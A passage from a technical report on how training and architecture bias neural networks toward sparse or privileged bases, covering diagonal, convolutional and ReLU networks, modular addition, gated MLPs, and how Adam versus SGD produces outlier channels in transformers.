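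A solution with few Fourier components usually depends on many inputs. Suppose the input has 100 positions and a classifier reads only one of them, with weight 1. The L1 norm of its weights is 1, but in the Fourier basis it has 100 coefficients of size 0.1, so their L1 norm is 10. The convolutional bias therefore works against classifiers that rely on a single input, the kind that an ordinary diagonal network favors.

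Filters in practice are much narrower than the input, a case Gunasekar and colleagues left open. Width changes the bias, as the narrowest filter shows. A filter one position wide multiplies every input by the same number, so the network has no separate products for different frequencies. With a single training example and small starting values, this network approaches the L2 solution.

### Fully connected layers

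In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A linear network built from such layers has many more products of weights than a diagonal one, but they do not make it favor sparsity in any basis. For classification, Gunasekar and colleagues explain the difference through the smallest sum of squared parameters that can produce a given coefficient vector β. In a two-layer diagonal network, where βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ, the sum is smallest when both factors have magnitude √|βⱼ|. Each coefficient then contributes 2|βⱼ|, so the total is twice the L1 norm of β. In a fully connected network, a single hidden unit can represent all of β, and the smallest sum is only twice the L2 norm.

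| Weights β | Cost in a diagonal network | Cost in a fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.79 |

In deeper fully connected networks, the cost still depends only on the L2 norm of β. Under the same convergence assumptions as before, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that a fully connected linear classifier with one output approaches the L2 solution at every depth.

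Regression needs a different argument because gradient flow does not simply minimize the size of the parameters, as the example of deep diagonal networks shows. For each training example, gradient descent changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by some multiple of that example, just as in ordinary regression. If the first layer starts at zero, training on the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 therefore ends at the L2 solution, (0.4, 0.8). A diagonal network is not restricted in this way because each step multiplies every coordinate of the example by a different parameter.

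Training never changes the incoming weights in directions perpendicular to the examples, so small random starting values leave a remainder there. Yun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the layers' relative sizes, deep fully connected linear networks reach the L2 solution as the starting values go to zero. Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, bounded the extra prediction error that the remainder causes. In sufficiently wide networks with a large enough last layer and middle layers that start as the identity matrix, this error goes to zero as the first layer's starting values shrink. They also trained three-layer networks on 100 examples and found that shrinking the last layer's starting values had a similar effect, though they could not prove this in general.

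Larger starting values leave these networks with a larger random remainder, which does not tend to lie along an axis, so they do not produce an L1 bias either.

### Products of full matrices and low rank

A linear network with several outputs has a weight matrix W with one row per output. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The strengths of these terms are the singular values of W, and the number of nonzero singular values is its rank. A low-rank matrix therefore uses few directions, but those directions can be any combinations of the individual inputs or outputs.

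When W is a product of full matrices that start at tiny values, gradient descent tends toward low rank. Suppose we know three entries of a two-by-two matrix and have to fill in the fourth:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? |

Setting the missing entry to 0 makes the matrix as sparse as possible and also minimizes the L2 norm of its entries. Setting it to 1 makes the rank as low as possible, because the two rows are then identical.

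Vardi (2022) recounts attempts to describe this bias exactly in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. In 2017, Gunasekar and coauthors conjectured that gradient flow from tiny starting values minimizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and thus their L1 norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices that commute are all diagonal in a shared set of axes, so this case reduces to a diagonal network in those axes, and Yun and colleagues recover it from their own theorem.

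Later work refuted the conjecture for general measurements. Vardi instead describes evidence that training from infinitesimal starting values greedily raises the rank step by step until the matrix fits the measurements, much as coordinates switch on one at a time in a diagonal network. Perhaps no norm can express this bias, because gradient flow sometimes approaches a solution at infinity. For example, if a matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown, a bias toward low rank can push x to infinity. The product of the two singular values is always 1, so the smaller one approaches zero only as x grows without limit.

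The preference for low rank does not favor any particular axes, because rotating a matrix's inputs or outputs changes the directions it uses but not its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has three zero entries, but rotating its inputs and outputs can turn it into the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), which has none. Both matrices have one nonzero singular value, equal to 1.

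### Rotation invariance in nonlinear networks

The argument about multiples of training examples also applies to the first layer of a nonlinear network. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, use it to prove a limit on what such networks can learn from noisy data. They call a learning algorithm rotation invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input together leaves its predictions unchanged. In symbols,

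ŷ(Ux | XUᵀ, y) = ŷ(x | X, y)

for every orthogonal matrix U, which is a rotation or a rotation combined with a reflection. The rows of X are the training inputs, y contains their labels, x is the test input and ŷ is the prediction. If the algorithm uses random starting weights, the two predictions need only have the same probability distribution. Rotation-equivariant training of the first layer produces this invariance: the incoming weights rotate with the data, so the predictions stay the same.

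Gradient descent has this property on any network with a fully connected first layer if that layer's starting weights have a rotationally symmetric distribution. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance meet this condition. The proof is by induction over training steps. It compares two copies of the network, one trained on the original inputs and the other on inputs rotated by U. Neuron i in the first layer starts with incoming weights wᵢ in the first copy and Uwᵢ in the second, and all later layers start identical.

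Suppose that this relation holds at some step. For an original input x, the second copy receives Ux, and neuron i computes the dot product Uwᵢ · Ux. Rotating both vectors does not change their dot product, so this equals wᵢ · x. The neurons in the two copies therefore have the same values, and the copies make the same predictions and have the same gradients in all later layers. In the first copy, the gradient for wᵢ is cᵢx, where the number cᵢ depends on the input only through the dot products. In the second copy, it is cᵢUx. With step size η, the new weights of the second copy are

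Uwᵢ − ηcᵢUx = U(wᵢ − ηcᵢx),

which are the rotated new weights of the first copy. Summing over several examples changes nothing, so the relation holds at the next step too, and hence throughout training.

The second copy must start with the rotated weights Uwᵢ. A rotationally symmetric initialization makes these exactly as likely as wᵢ, so training on rotated data produces the same distribution of predictions as training on the original data. The later layers can have any form and use any nonlinear function. The proof fails if the first layer stores each incoming weight as a product uⱼvⱼ, because the gradient then multiplies each coordinate of the input by a different number.

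### The cost when only one input matters

Warmuth and colleagues calculated what this invariance costs on a simple task. There are d inputs, and the correct label is just the first input plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The training set contains md examples, made of m copies of the same d inputs with fresh noise in each label. Those d inputs are at right angles to one another and have a random orientation, and their coordinates have an average square of 1. The error is the expected squared error on a test example, minus the σ² that no predictor can avoid. For every rotation-invariant algorithm, the expected error is at least

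(d − 1)/d · σ²/(σ² + m).

With d = 100, σ = 1 and m = 4, this bound is 0.99 × 1/5 = 0.198. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so after 400 examples even the best rotation-invariant algorithm still has about a fifth of that error. The bound falls to 0.01 after 9,800 examples.

The proof replaces the original target, which is the first input, with a weighted sum of inputs whose weight vector has length 1 and a random direction. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error for every direction, so its error on the original task equals its average over all of them. No algorithm can have a lower average error than the best possible predictor for a target with a random direction, and the proof then calculates how low that predictor's error can be. Ridge regression, which fits the data with an added penalty on the squared L2 norm, has an error of σ²/(σ² + m), or 0.2 in the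 example. This is very close to the bound, so the bound could hardly be raised.

In ordinary least squares, the 99 irrelevant weights pick up noise of typical size σ/√(md) = 0.05, and the squared errors of all 100 weights add up to about 0.25. Ridge regression reduces this to 0.2 by shrinking every weight by the same factor, including the relevant one.

Elementwise products can do better because the relevant weight, whose least-squares value is near 1, at first grows much faster than weights whose values are near 0.05. Warmuth and colleagues proved an upper bound for a linear network with weights uᵢvᵢ, trained for 4√d steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

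33σ² ln(2d/δ)/(4md)

plus a term that is negligible for the values below. The bound has d in the denominator, whereas the lower bound for rotation-invariant algorithms barely depends on d. It requires m to be at least 8σ² ln(2d/δ), though, which for d = 100, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05 means at least 67 copies rather than four.

| Inputs d | Copies m | Least error with rotation invariance | Upper bound with products |
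|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.0146 | 0.0102 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 |

The proven advantage is thus small with a hundred inputs and nearly a hundredfold with ten thousand. It also depends on stopping training early. These training sets have at least as many examples as inputs, so only one set of weights minimizes the training error, and both kinds of network reach it if training continues long enough. The bias changes only the weights a network passes through on the way, and the product network passes close to the sparse target before it fits the noise.

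The advantage is also limited to targets that are sparse in the network's own coordinate basis. The lower bound on the average over all target directions applies to every algorithm, including the product network, so if it does better on targets along its axes, it must do worse on others.

Ng (2004) and Li, Zhang and Arora (2021) proved earlier forms of the result, both for classification. The earlier bounds hold only when there are fewer examples than inputs. In the simplest version, an algorithm that has seen k of d orthogonal examples has an error of at least 1 − k/d, a bound that reaches zero when k = d. Warmuth and colleagues extended the bound beyond that point by adding noise.

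### Data with axes of their own

The lower bound also assumes that the input distribution is rotationally symmetric, which is rarely true of real data. If one input varies more than the others, gradient descent learns its weight faster, so a rotation-invariant algorithm can favor that input.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, and the first has four times the variance of the second. In ordinary linear regression trained from zero, the gap between each weight and its final value shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the input's variance. When the first weight has covered 90 percent of the distance, the second has covered only 44 percent. If the first input is the relevant one, stopping then keeps most of the signal and less than half of the noise in the second weight.

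Warmuth and colleagues show paths of this kind bending toward the sparse target. When they rotate the inputs, the paths rotate too and no longer pass near the target. The preferred direction therefore comes from the data and helps only if it happens to match the target. A method equivalent to training with products still moves toward the sparse target after the rotation.

Unequal variances are only one form of asymmetry. If each input coordinate is independently +1 or −1, all coordinates have the same variance and none are correlated, but the possible input vectors form the corners of a cube, and a rotation moves those corners. An algorithm could in principle find the axes from that shape and still be rotation invariant. The theorem does not settle whether gradient descent uses this kind of structure in real data, although Warmuth and colleagues found that extra noise pixels hurt a fully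 connected image classifier much more than one with products in its first layer.

Even where the theorem applies in full, it concerns only the coordinates of the network's input. Rotating the inputs rotates each first-layer neuron's incoming weights and leaves its activation on every example unchanged, so the neuron responds to the same feature or mix of features as before. Rotation invariance is therefore compatible with hidden neurons that each respond to one feature and with hidden neurons that mix several.

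## Hidden neurons in dense nonlinear networks

Dense (fully connected) layers lack the diagonal network's bias toward the input axes. But the hidden layer has a similar product of parameters, because each neuron's incoming weights multiply its outgoing weights. A bias toward sparsity could therefore act on neurons and favor using few of them, which is different from giving each feature its own neuron.

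### Which changes of basis a hidden layer allows

Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is A·σ(Wx). Row j of W holds neuron j's incoming weights, wⱼ, and column j of A holds its outgoing weights, aⱼ. If the layer is linear, so that σ does nothing, then for any invertible matrix G

AWx = (AG⁻¹)(GW)x.

As with word embeddings, G can mix the neurons in any way without changing the output. Rotations also leave training unchanged. If each layer's starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every rotated version of the trained hidden layer is as likely as the original. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies how features appear in two-layer networks that start from small weights. For linear networks, it tracks orthogonal directions instead of neurons, because the freedom to mix neurons entangles them with one another.

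A ReLU removes nearly all of the freedom. Let z be the vector of weighted sums that enter the ReLU. Suppose mixing them with an invertible matrix G before the ReLU has the same effect as applying some linear map H after it, so that ReLU(Gz) = H·ReLU(z) for every z. Let gⱼ and hⱼ be the j-th columns of G and H.

- If z has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the condition gives ReLU(gⱼ) = hⱼ. With −1 in that position it gives ReLU(−gⱼ) = 0. So gⱼ has no negative entries, and hⱼ = gⱼ.
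- If z has a 1 in position j and a −1 in position k, the condition gives ReLU(gⱼ − gₖ) = gⱼ. Wherever gⱼ has a positive entry, gₖ must therefore have a zero.

Each row of G then has at most one nonzero entry. Since G is invertible, it has exactly one positive entry in each row and column, so it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

The neuron basis of a ReLU layer is therefore privileged, but whether features align with it depends on which arrangements training prefers.

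### A cost that adds up over neurons

A ReLU neuron adds aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x) to the output. Doubling wⱼ and halving aⱼ changes nothing, so the neuron's strength is the product of the two lengths, ‖aⱼ‖·‖wⱼ‖. For a network with a single output, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, write gradient flow as

daⱼ/dt = Dⱼ·wⱼ and dwⱼ/dt = aⱼDⱼ.

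The vector Dⱼ is a sum of the training inputs on which neuron j is active, each weighted by the remaining error on that input. The weights aⱼ and wⱼ each grow at a rate proportional to the size of the other, like the two factors of a weight in a diagonal network, and aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² stays constant. If both start small, |aⱼ| and ‖wⱼ‖ therefore remain nearly equal throughout training.

As with the two factors of a diagonal weight, matching lengths give the smallest sum of squares for a given strength. Added up over all neurons, half of that smallest sum is

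C = ‖a₁‖·‖w₁‖ + ‖a₂‖·‖w₂‖ + …

In a diagonal network, each coordinate is like a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and C becomes the L1 norm of the products of those weights. In a dense network, C uses an L2 norm within each neuron and an L1 norm across neurons, so it favors few neurons but does not favor any input direction over another. Strictly, it favors few distinct directions rather than few neurons, because splitting a neuron into two parallel ones of half the strength leaves C unchanged.

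A function's variation norm is the smallest C with which a ReLU network of any width can represent it. Boursier and colleagues note that fitting data with the smallest sum of squared parameters is equivalent to choosing the function with the smallest variation norm among those that fit the data. They do not determine which functions these are in general, so small examples are more informative here.

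### Two inputs, worked through

The calculations in this part are original to this report. The two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each represent a feature, and the hidden neurons are ReLUs without bias terms.

Suppose first that both inputs must give the output 1. Two separate neurons, one reading each input, have strength 1 each, so C = 2. One neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 1 gives the same outputs with C = √2 ≈ 1.41. No network has a smaller C, because a neuron of strength s adds at most √2·s to the sum of the two outputs, which must be 2. Minimizing C therefore favors a neuron that responds to both features.

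Now suppose the network has two outputs, and must turn (1, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1). Using a separate neuron for each input again costs 2. In a linear network, two neurons that read the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, with outgoing weights equal to their incoming weights, also cost 2, so minimizing the cost doesn't favor either solution.

With ReLUs, the tie disappears. On the input (1, 0), the neuron with incoming weights (−1, 1)/√2 receives a negative number and outputs zero, so a third neuron with incoming weights (1, −1)/√2 is needed to restore the lost value. The penalty for the three neurons is 3 if their outgoing weights still copy their incoming ones, and 1 + √3, or about 2.73, if the outgoing weights are chosen freely. Dropping the neuron with incoming weights (1, 1)/√2 gives a penalty of 2√2, or about 2.83. All three penalties exceed 2.

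In fact every solution that costs 2 has one input per neuron. Let rⱼ be the pair of values that neuron j takes on the two inputs, which are the entries of wⱼ with any negative ones replaced by zero. The correct outputs add up to 2, and neuron j contributes aⱼ·rⱼ to that total, so

2 = Σ aⱼ·rⱼ ≤ Σ ‖aⱼ‖·‖rⱼ‖ ≤ Σ ‖aⱼ‖·‖wⱼ‖ = C.

A cost of exactly 2 requires equality at both steps. For every contributing neuron, this means that aⱼ = cⱼrⱼ with cⱼ > 0, and that wⱼ has no negative entries, so rⱼ = wⱼ. The second output on the first input is the sum of cⱼ·wⱼ₁·wⱼ₂ over all neurons, and it must be zero. No term is negative, so every term is zero, and each neuron has at least one incoming weight equal to zero.

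This conclusion doesn't apply to the linear network because its incoming weights can be negative. Its two neurons at 45 degrees contribute ½ and −½ to the unwanted output, and these cancel.

The same proof works for any number of mutually orthogonal inputs with mutually orthogonal outputs, and the inputs need not lie along the coordinate axes. If we rotate both inputs by 30 degrees, the neurons that minimize the penalty rotate with them. The penalty can put each feature on its own neuron, but the data determine the features.

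### Features with overlapping outputs

The two cases are the ends of a range. Suppose the required outputs both have length 1 and form an angle θ. A single neuron that responds equally to both inputs can supply a small amount s of each output, in the direction halfway between the two targets. This adds √2·s to the penalty, but it lets the separate neurons shrink, which reduces the penalty by about 2s·cos(θ/2). Sharing therefore lowers the total penalty for every angle below 90 degrees.

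| Outputs required for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Cost of separate neurons | Smallest cost | Neurons in the cheapest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | All read both inputs equally |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.90 | At least one reads both inputs |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | Each reads one input |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Each reads one input |

Outputs at right angles are thus the borderline case, and any positive overlap favors some mixing. In a language model, two features overlap in this sense if they raise the probabilities of some of the same words. The Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated topics fits the top row of the table. The match is only suggestive, because the calculation assumes two isolated inputs and nobody has traced the neuron's origin to this effect.

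The argument also requires at least as many neurons as features. With one neuron and two features, every output is a multiple of the same vector a₁, so the network cannot produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1). More generally, a layer with fewer neurons than features cannot exactly fit outputs that are all at right angles. The trained network must then drop some features or represent them with interference, as in the networks that represent five features in two dimensions.

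### Whether training reaches the cheapest solution

Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow minimizes the sum of squared parameters in one setting, where the network has a single output, the training inputs are orthogonal, and the starting weights are tiny. Early in training, the neurons stay small but change direction. The neurons that matter for the positive targets turn toward the sum of the corresponding inputs, each weighted by its target. They then grow until they fit all the positive targets, while the others remain near zero. A separate set of neurons later fits the negative targets in the same way. The finished network is equivalent to one with only two neurons, regardless of its width or the number of training examples.

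The merging in the top row of the table also happens on a larger scale. If fifty inputs have positive targets, one neuron's direction covers all fifty. The result requires at least one neuron to start out active on all the positive examples and another on all the negative ones. With random starting weights, this takes a width that grows exponentially with the number of examples. The starting weights must also shrink exponentially as that number grows. When the inputs are not at right angles, neurons can change direction while they grow, and the proof no longer applies.

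That theorem does not cover networks with several outputs, but the early phase of their training is easy to work out. Kunin and colleagues define a small neuron's utility as the average dot product between its output and the remaining error, and they show that small neurons turn in the direction that increases it. When the target output is 1 for both inputs, utility is highest for incoming weights along (1, 1), so neurons begin to merge the features immediately. When the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a neuron along (1, 1) with matching outgoing weights has exactly the same utility as one along an axis, so nothing pushes neurons to separate the features until they have grown enough to change the output. Mixed neurons then produce some of the wrong output for each input, and the remaining error favors neurons closer to the axes. This is an inference from the utility function, and it does not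 establish that training finishes the separation.

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that when a single ReLU neuron is trained from zero, no function of the weights describes which solution it reaches, except one that is constant away from zero. The paper's example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For every γ, any weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit perfectly, because the neuron is inactive on the last input. But training gives s = 0 when γ = 0, about −0.04 when γ = 1 and about −0.21 when γ = 5.

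The dependence on γ arises during training. At first, the neuron is active on the last input, whose target is zero, so gradient flow lowers the third weight to reduce the error. Once the neuron becomes inactive on that input, the third weight stops changing. A function of the weights alone cannot explain why training reaches three different endpoints when the set of solutions is the same. Since rotating the data rotates the training path in the same way, Vardi and Shamir could extend the example to all directions and rule out every such function.

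In this example, at γ = 5, the norm of the trained weights is less than 0.1 percent above the smallest possible, and Vardi and Shamir proved that it can never be more than twice the smallest. For a neuron with a trained outgoing weight, they found that the balance between incoming and outgoing weights is the only exact bias that a function of the parameters can express, although this result depends on an assumption that they supported by experiment. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not contradict this, because it holds only for inputs at right angles to each other.

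Classification has a stronger general theory but a weaker guarantee. According to Vardi, once the loss is small enough, gradient flow on many ReLU networks converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest parameters that separate the classes. This point need not even be a local optimum. The theorem also requires homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with residual connections, such as transformers, lack this property.

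All these arguments for a small C depend on small starting weights, at least when training stops at a realistic loss. With large starting weights, each neuron's direction barely changes, and the network fits the data through many slight adjustments. A neuron that initially responds to a random mixture of features therefore responds to nearly the same mixture at the end.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is one nonlinear task with a complete answer. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each possible value of a and b has its own input unit, so each input axis corresponds to one number. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues analyzed a network whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score for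 answer c, where u, v and w are lists of that neuron's weights.

They looked for the network with the largest margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the best wrong one on the worst example, for a given size of the weights. They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has neurons of the form

u(a) = λ cos(2πζa/p + θᵤ), v(b) = λ cos(2πζb/p + θᵥ), w(c) = λ cos(2πζc/p + θᵤ + θᵥ).

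Each neuron has a single frequency ζ, and together the neurons cover all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Squaring the sum of the waves in a and b creates a product of two cosines, which contains a wave in a + b. The outgoing weights compare that wave with c. If the neurons have suitable frequencies and phases, adding their contributions gives the correct c the highest score.

The preference for one frequency comes from a product of three amplitudes. Averaged over the data, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to the sum, over frequencies, of the product of its amplitudes in u, v and w. If a neuron divides its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each triple product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what a single frequency gives. If the contribution were a product of two amplitudes,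 the halves would add up to 100 percent and specializing would not increase the contribution, as in the linear network above.

Morwani and colleagues measured the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's full weight vector and adding the cubes. For neurons that square their input, this sum is the natural counterpart of C, because splitting a neuron into parallel copies leaves the sum unchanged. Networks they trained with a penalty on this sum had almost exactly one frequency per neuron. ReLU networks trained with an ordinary L2 penalty were nearly as concentrated, typically with about 90 percent of a neuron's power at one frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers.

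Each neuron takes input from every possible value of a and b, with weights that rise and fall in a wave at the neuron's frequency, so none of these frequencies is an input coordinate. The features come from the structure of addition, because increasing a by 1 shifts every wave without changing its frequency. The theorem gives only half of alignment, because each neuron handles one frequency but the construction in the proof uses eight neurons with different phases for each frequency. Removing one neuron therefore leaves its feature mostly in place.

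Specialization takes a different form in another task from the same paper. The network must multiply k selected inputs, each of which is 1 or −1, and ignore all the others. The networks with the largest margin are sparse in the input basis because they put no weight on the irrelevant inputs, but each active neuron has equally large weights on all k relevant ones.

Largest-margin theorems describe the best network, but training may not reach it. Two later papers studied training itself. Kunin and colleagues allowed each number to have a more general code than a single active input unit. They showed that every local maximum of a small neuron's utility has a single frequency, so almost every starting point leads to one. The network then learns frequencies in order of their strength in the code. In one experiment, 18 neurons learned the three waves of a code in that order and divided into groups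 by frequency. The full account assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and no one has yet proved in general that it matches gradient flow.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used the cross-entropy loss. They trained 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23 and found one dominant frequency in every neuron, with all 11 frequencies present. Their proof covers the early part of training for neurons that square their input and start small. While the weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently. If αₖ and βₖ are the incoming and outgoing amplitudes of frequency k, then approximately

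dαₖ/dt = 2p·αₖβₖ·cos δₖ and dβₖ/dt = p·αₖ²·cos δₖ.

The angle δₖ measures the mismatch between the incoming and outgoing phases, and training reduces it. When all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch becomes dominant.

Growth here is proportional to the square of the amplitude, as in a diagonal network of depth three, so small leads become large. For example, suppose two frequencies have matched phases and one starts 10 percent larger in both amplitudes. According to these equations, the smaller one has grown only elevenfold when the larger one becomes infinite. The approximation fails before then, but by that time one frequency can dominate. He and colleagues found that ReLU neurons also have small amplitudes at multiples of the main frequency, and calculated that the push toward the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r².

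### Elementwise products inside transformers

Because transformers contain products that act on coordinates one at a time, the diagonal argument might apply to them directly. No theorem above covers a full transformer, so the conclusions here are inferences from its architecture.

Normalization layers are the closest match. Before a block reads the residual stream, a typical normalization layer rescales the whole vector and then multiplies each channel i by a trained gain γᵢ. The next matrix multiplies that channel by its own column of weights, mᵢ, so the block reads channel i through the product γᵢmᵢ. If these products are held fixed, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared gains and weights is the sum of |γᵢ|·‖mᵢ‖ over channels. This is an L1 norm across channels, so minimizing it in principle favors reading few of them.

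Two things weaken the argument. First, gains commonly start at 1 and the matrices start at random values rather than near zero, so training begins far from the small, balanced products that produce an L1 bias in diagonal networks. Second, the coordinates are channels of the residual stream. A bias toward reading few channels would somewhat favor features that lie along channels, but it would not imply anything about neurons in the MLP.

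Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use gated MLPs, where the products do belong to neurons. Each hidden unit computes

φ(gⱼ·x)·(vⱼ·x),

where gⱼ and vⱼ are two separate lists of incoming weights and φ is a nonlinear function. The outgoing weights aⱼ then multiply the result. Even if φ did nothing, this product would privilege the neuron basis. Mixing the units before the multiplication would create cross terms between the gate of one unit and the other input of another, and no linear map could remove them afterwards. Only reordering and rescaling avoid such terms.

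The diagonal argument does not apply directly to gated units, because a diagonal network multiplies two parameters to form one fixed weight, whereas a gated unit multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. The modular addition network is a better comparison. If φ is linear or a ReLU, a gated unit's strength is a product of three lengths, ‖aⱼ‖·‖gⱼ‖·‖vⱼ‖. An L2 penalty on the weights then favors using few units more strongly than it does in an ordinary ReLU layer. Splitting a gated unit into two parallel halves raises the smallest possible sum of squared weights by 26 percent, while splitting an ordinary ReLU neuron leaves that sum unchanged.

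A gated unit could also specialize because it multiplies three factors. A task might require the network to multiply one property of the text by a matching property and send each product to its own output. A unit that divides its weights between two such pairs would then achieve only 71 percent of what a specialized unit does, by the same calculation as for two frequencies. The symmetry of addition produces these matched triples, but it is unknown whether predicting text does too. The smooth functions that gated MLPs use for φ also lack the exact scaling that the calculation assumes.

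Attention heads also multiply trained weights. Kunin and colleagues show that a head with one-dimensional queries and keys and no softmax behaves like a neuron with three factors. On a linear regression task, each head's queries and keys align with one principal component of the inputs, so the direction again depends on the data. Principal components are directions along which the inputs vary independently of each other. In a standard head with many dimensions, queries and keys interact through a dot product, and rotating both together leaves it unchanged. The dimensions inside such a head are therefore as interchangeable as the neurons of a linear layer, unless the design adds something that acts on particular coordinates.

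## Optimizers that depend on the coordinate system

A transformer's architecture does not favor any particular coordinate basis for the residual stream or for the dimensions inside an attention head, but the training procedure can. Gradient descent treats all rotations alike, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, depends on the basis because it gives every weight its own step size. Most of the evidence suggests, however, that this dependence does not place features on single coordinates.

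### Why Adam's step does not rotate

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by

−η · m/(√v + ε),

where η is the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with small gradients can therefore move as fast as one with large gradients.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that gradient descent commutes with rotations. If a rotation R turns the whole space of weights, and the loss f with it, the gradient at Rw is R∇f(w). A step then leads to

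Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the rotated copy of the ordinary step. The proof fails for Adam because squaring the entries of a vector does not commute with rotation.

A single gradient, (3, 1), shows this. On the first step, after a standard correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient and v is its square, so Adam moves each weight by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. With η = 0.1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, the results are as follows.

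| | Original | Rotated copy | Rotated copy, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, 1) |
| Squared entries | (9, 1) | (2, 8) | (7.07, 4.24) |
| Gradient descent step | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.14, −0.28) | (−0.3, −0.1) |
| Adam's first step | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.14, 0) |

The first and last columns agree for a rotation-equivariant procedure, but they differ for Adam. Adam does commute with a 90-degree rotation, because that only swaps the two entries and flips one sign.

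### Outlier channels in the residual stream

The first sign that the coordinate system matters in language models came from Tim Dettmers, who reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers line up with individual coordinates, since a large feature would spread over many coordinates if the choice of axes were arbitrary.

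They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and some researchers subtract this 3 and report excess kurtosis. The Gaussian is the right comparison because the entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space, or of a sum of such directions, behave like independent Gaussian draws. Kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, though a value of 3 does not rule one out.

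Kurtosis is very sensitive to single channels. If a vector has 1,280 entries, with 1,279 split about evenly between 1 and −1 and the remaining one equal to 20, its kurtosis is about 73.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels had activations above 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch, and kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

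They then looked for the cause by elimination. Standard layer normalization treats channels separately, so they replaced it with a version that has one trained scale for the whole vector. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. They also considered the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its loss, so its computations did not rely on the original axes.

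Two further models had fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation. Kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks read. In the second, each read and write operation had its own rotation, and only slight tails remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. The outliers thus appear in the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights, and they depend on many blocks sharing those coordinates. Adam normalizes gradients in the same coordinates, which made it the main suspected cause, but the experiments never changed the optimizer.

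A later experiment trained the same 12-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Momentum averages past gradients and leaves SGD rotation-equivariant. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is one reason such comparisons use small models. *S2D* (2026) cites this contrast as evidence that the size of outliers is an artifact of optimization. It also cites work that linked outliers to the large step sizes Adam gives some coordinates and reduced the outliers by making the step sizes less adaptive.

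### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimizer, made it practical to test the idea on larger models. It averages the gradients of a weight matrix and then replaces every nonzero singular value of the average with approximately 1. Rotating the matrix's inputs or outputs rotates the singular directions without changing the singular values, so Muon's update rotates in the same way.

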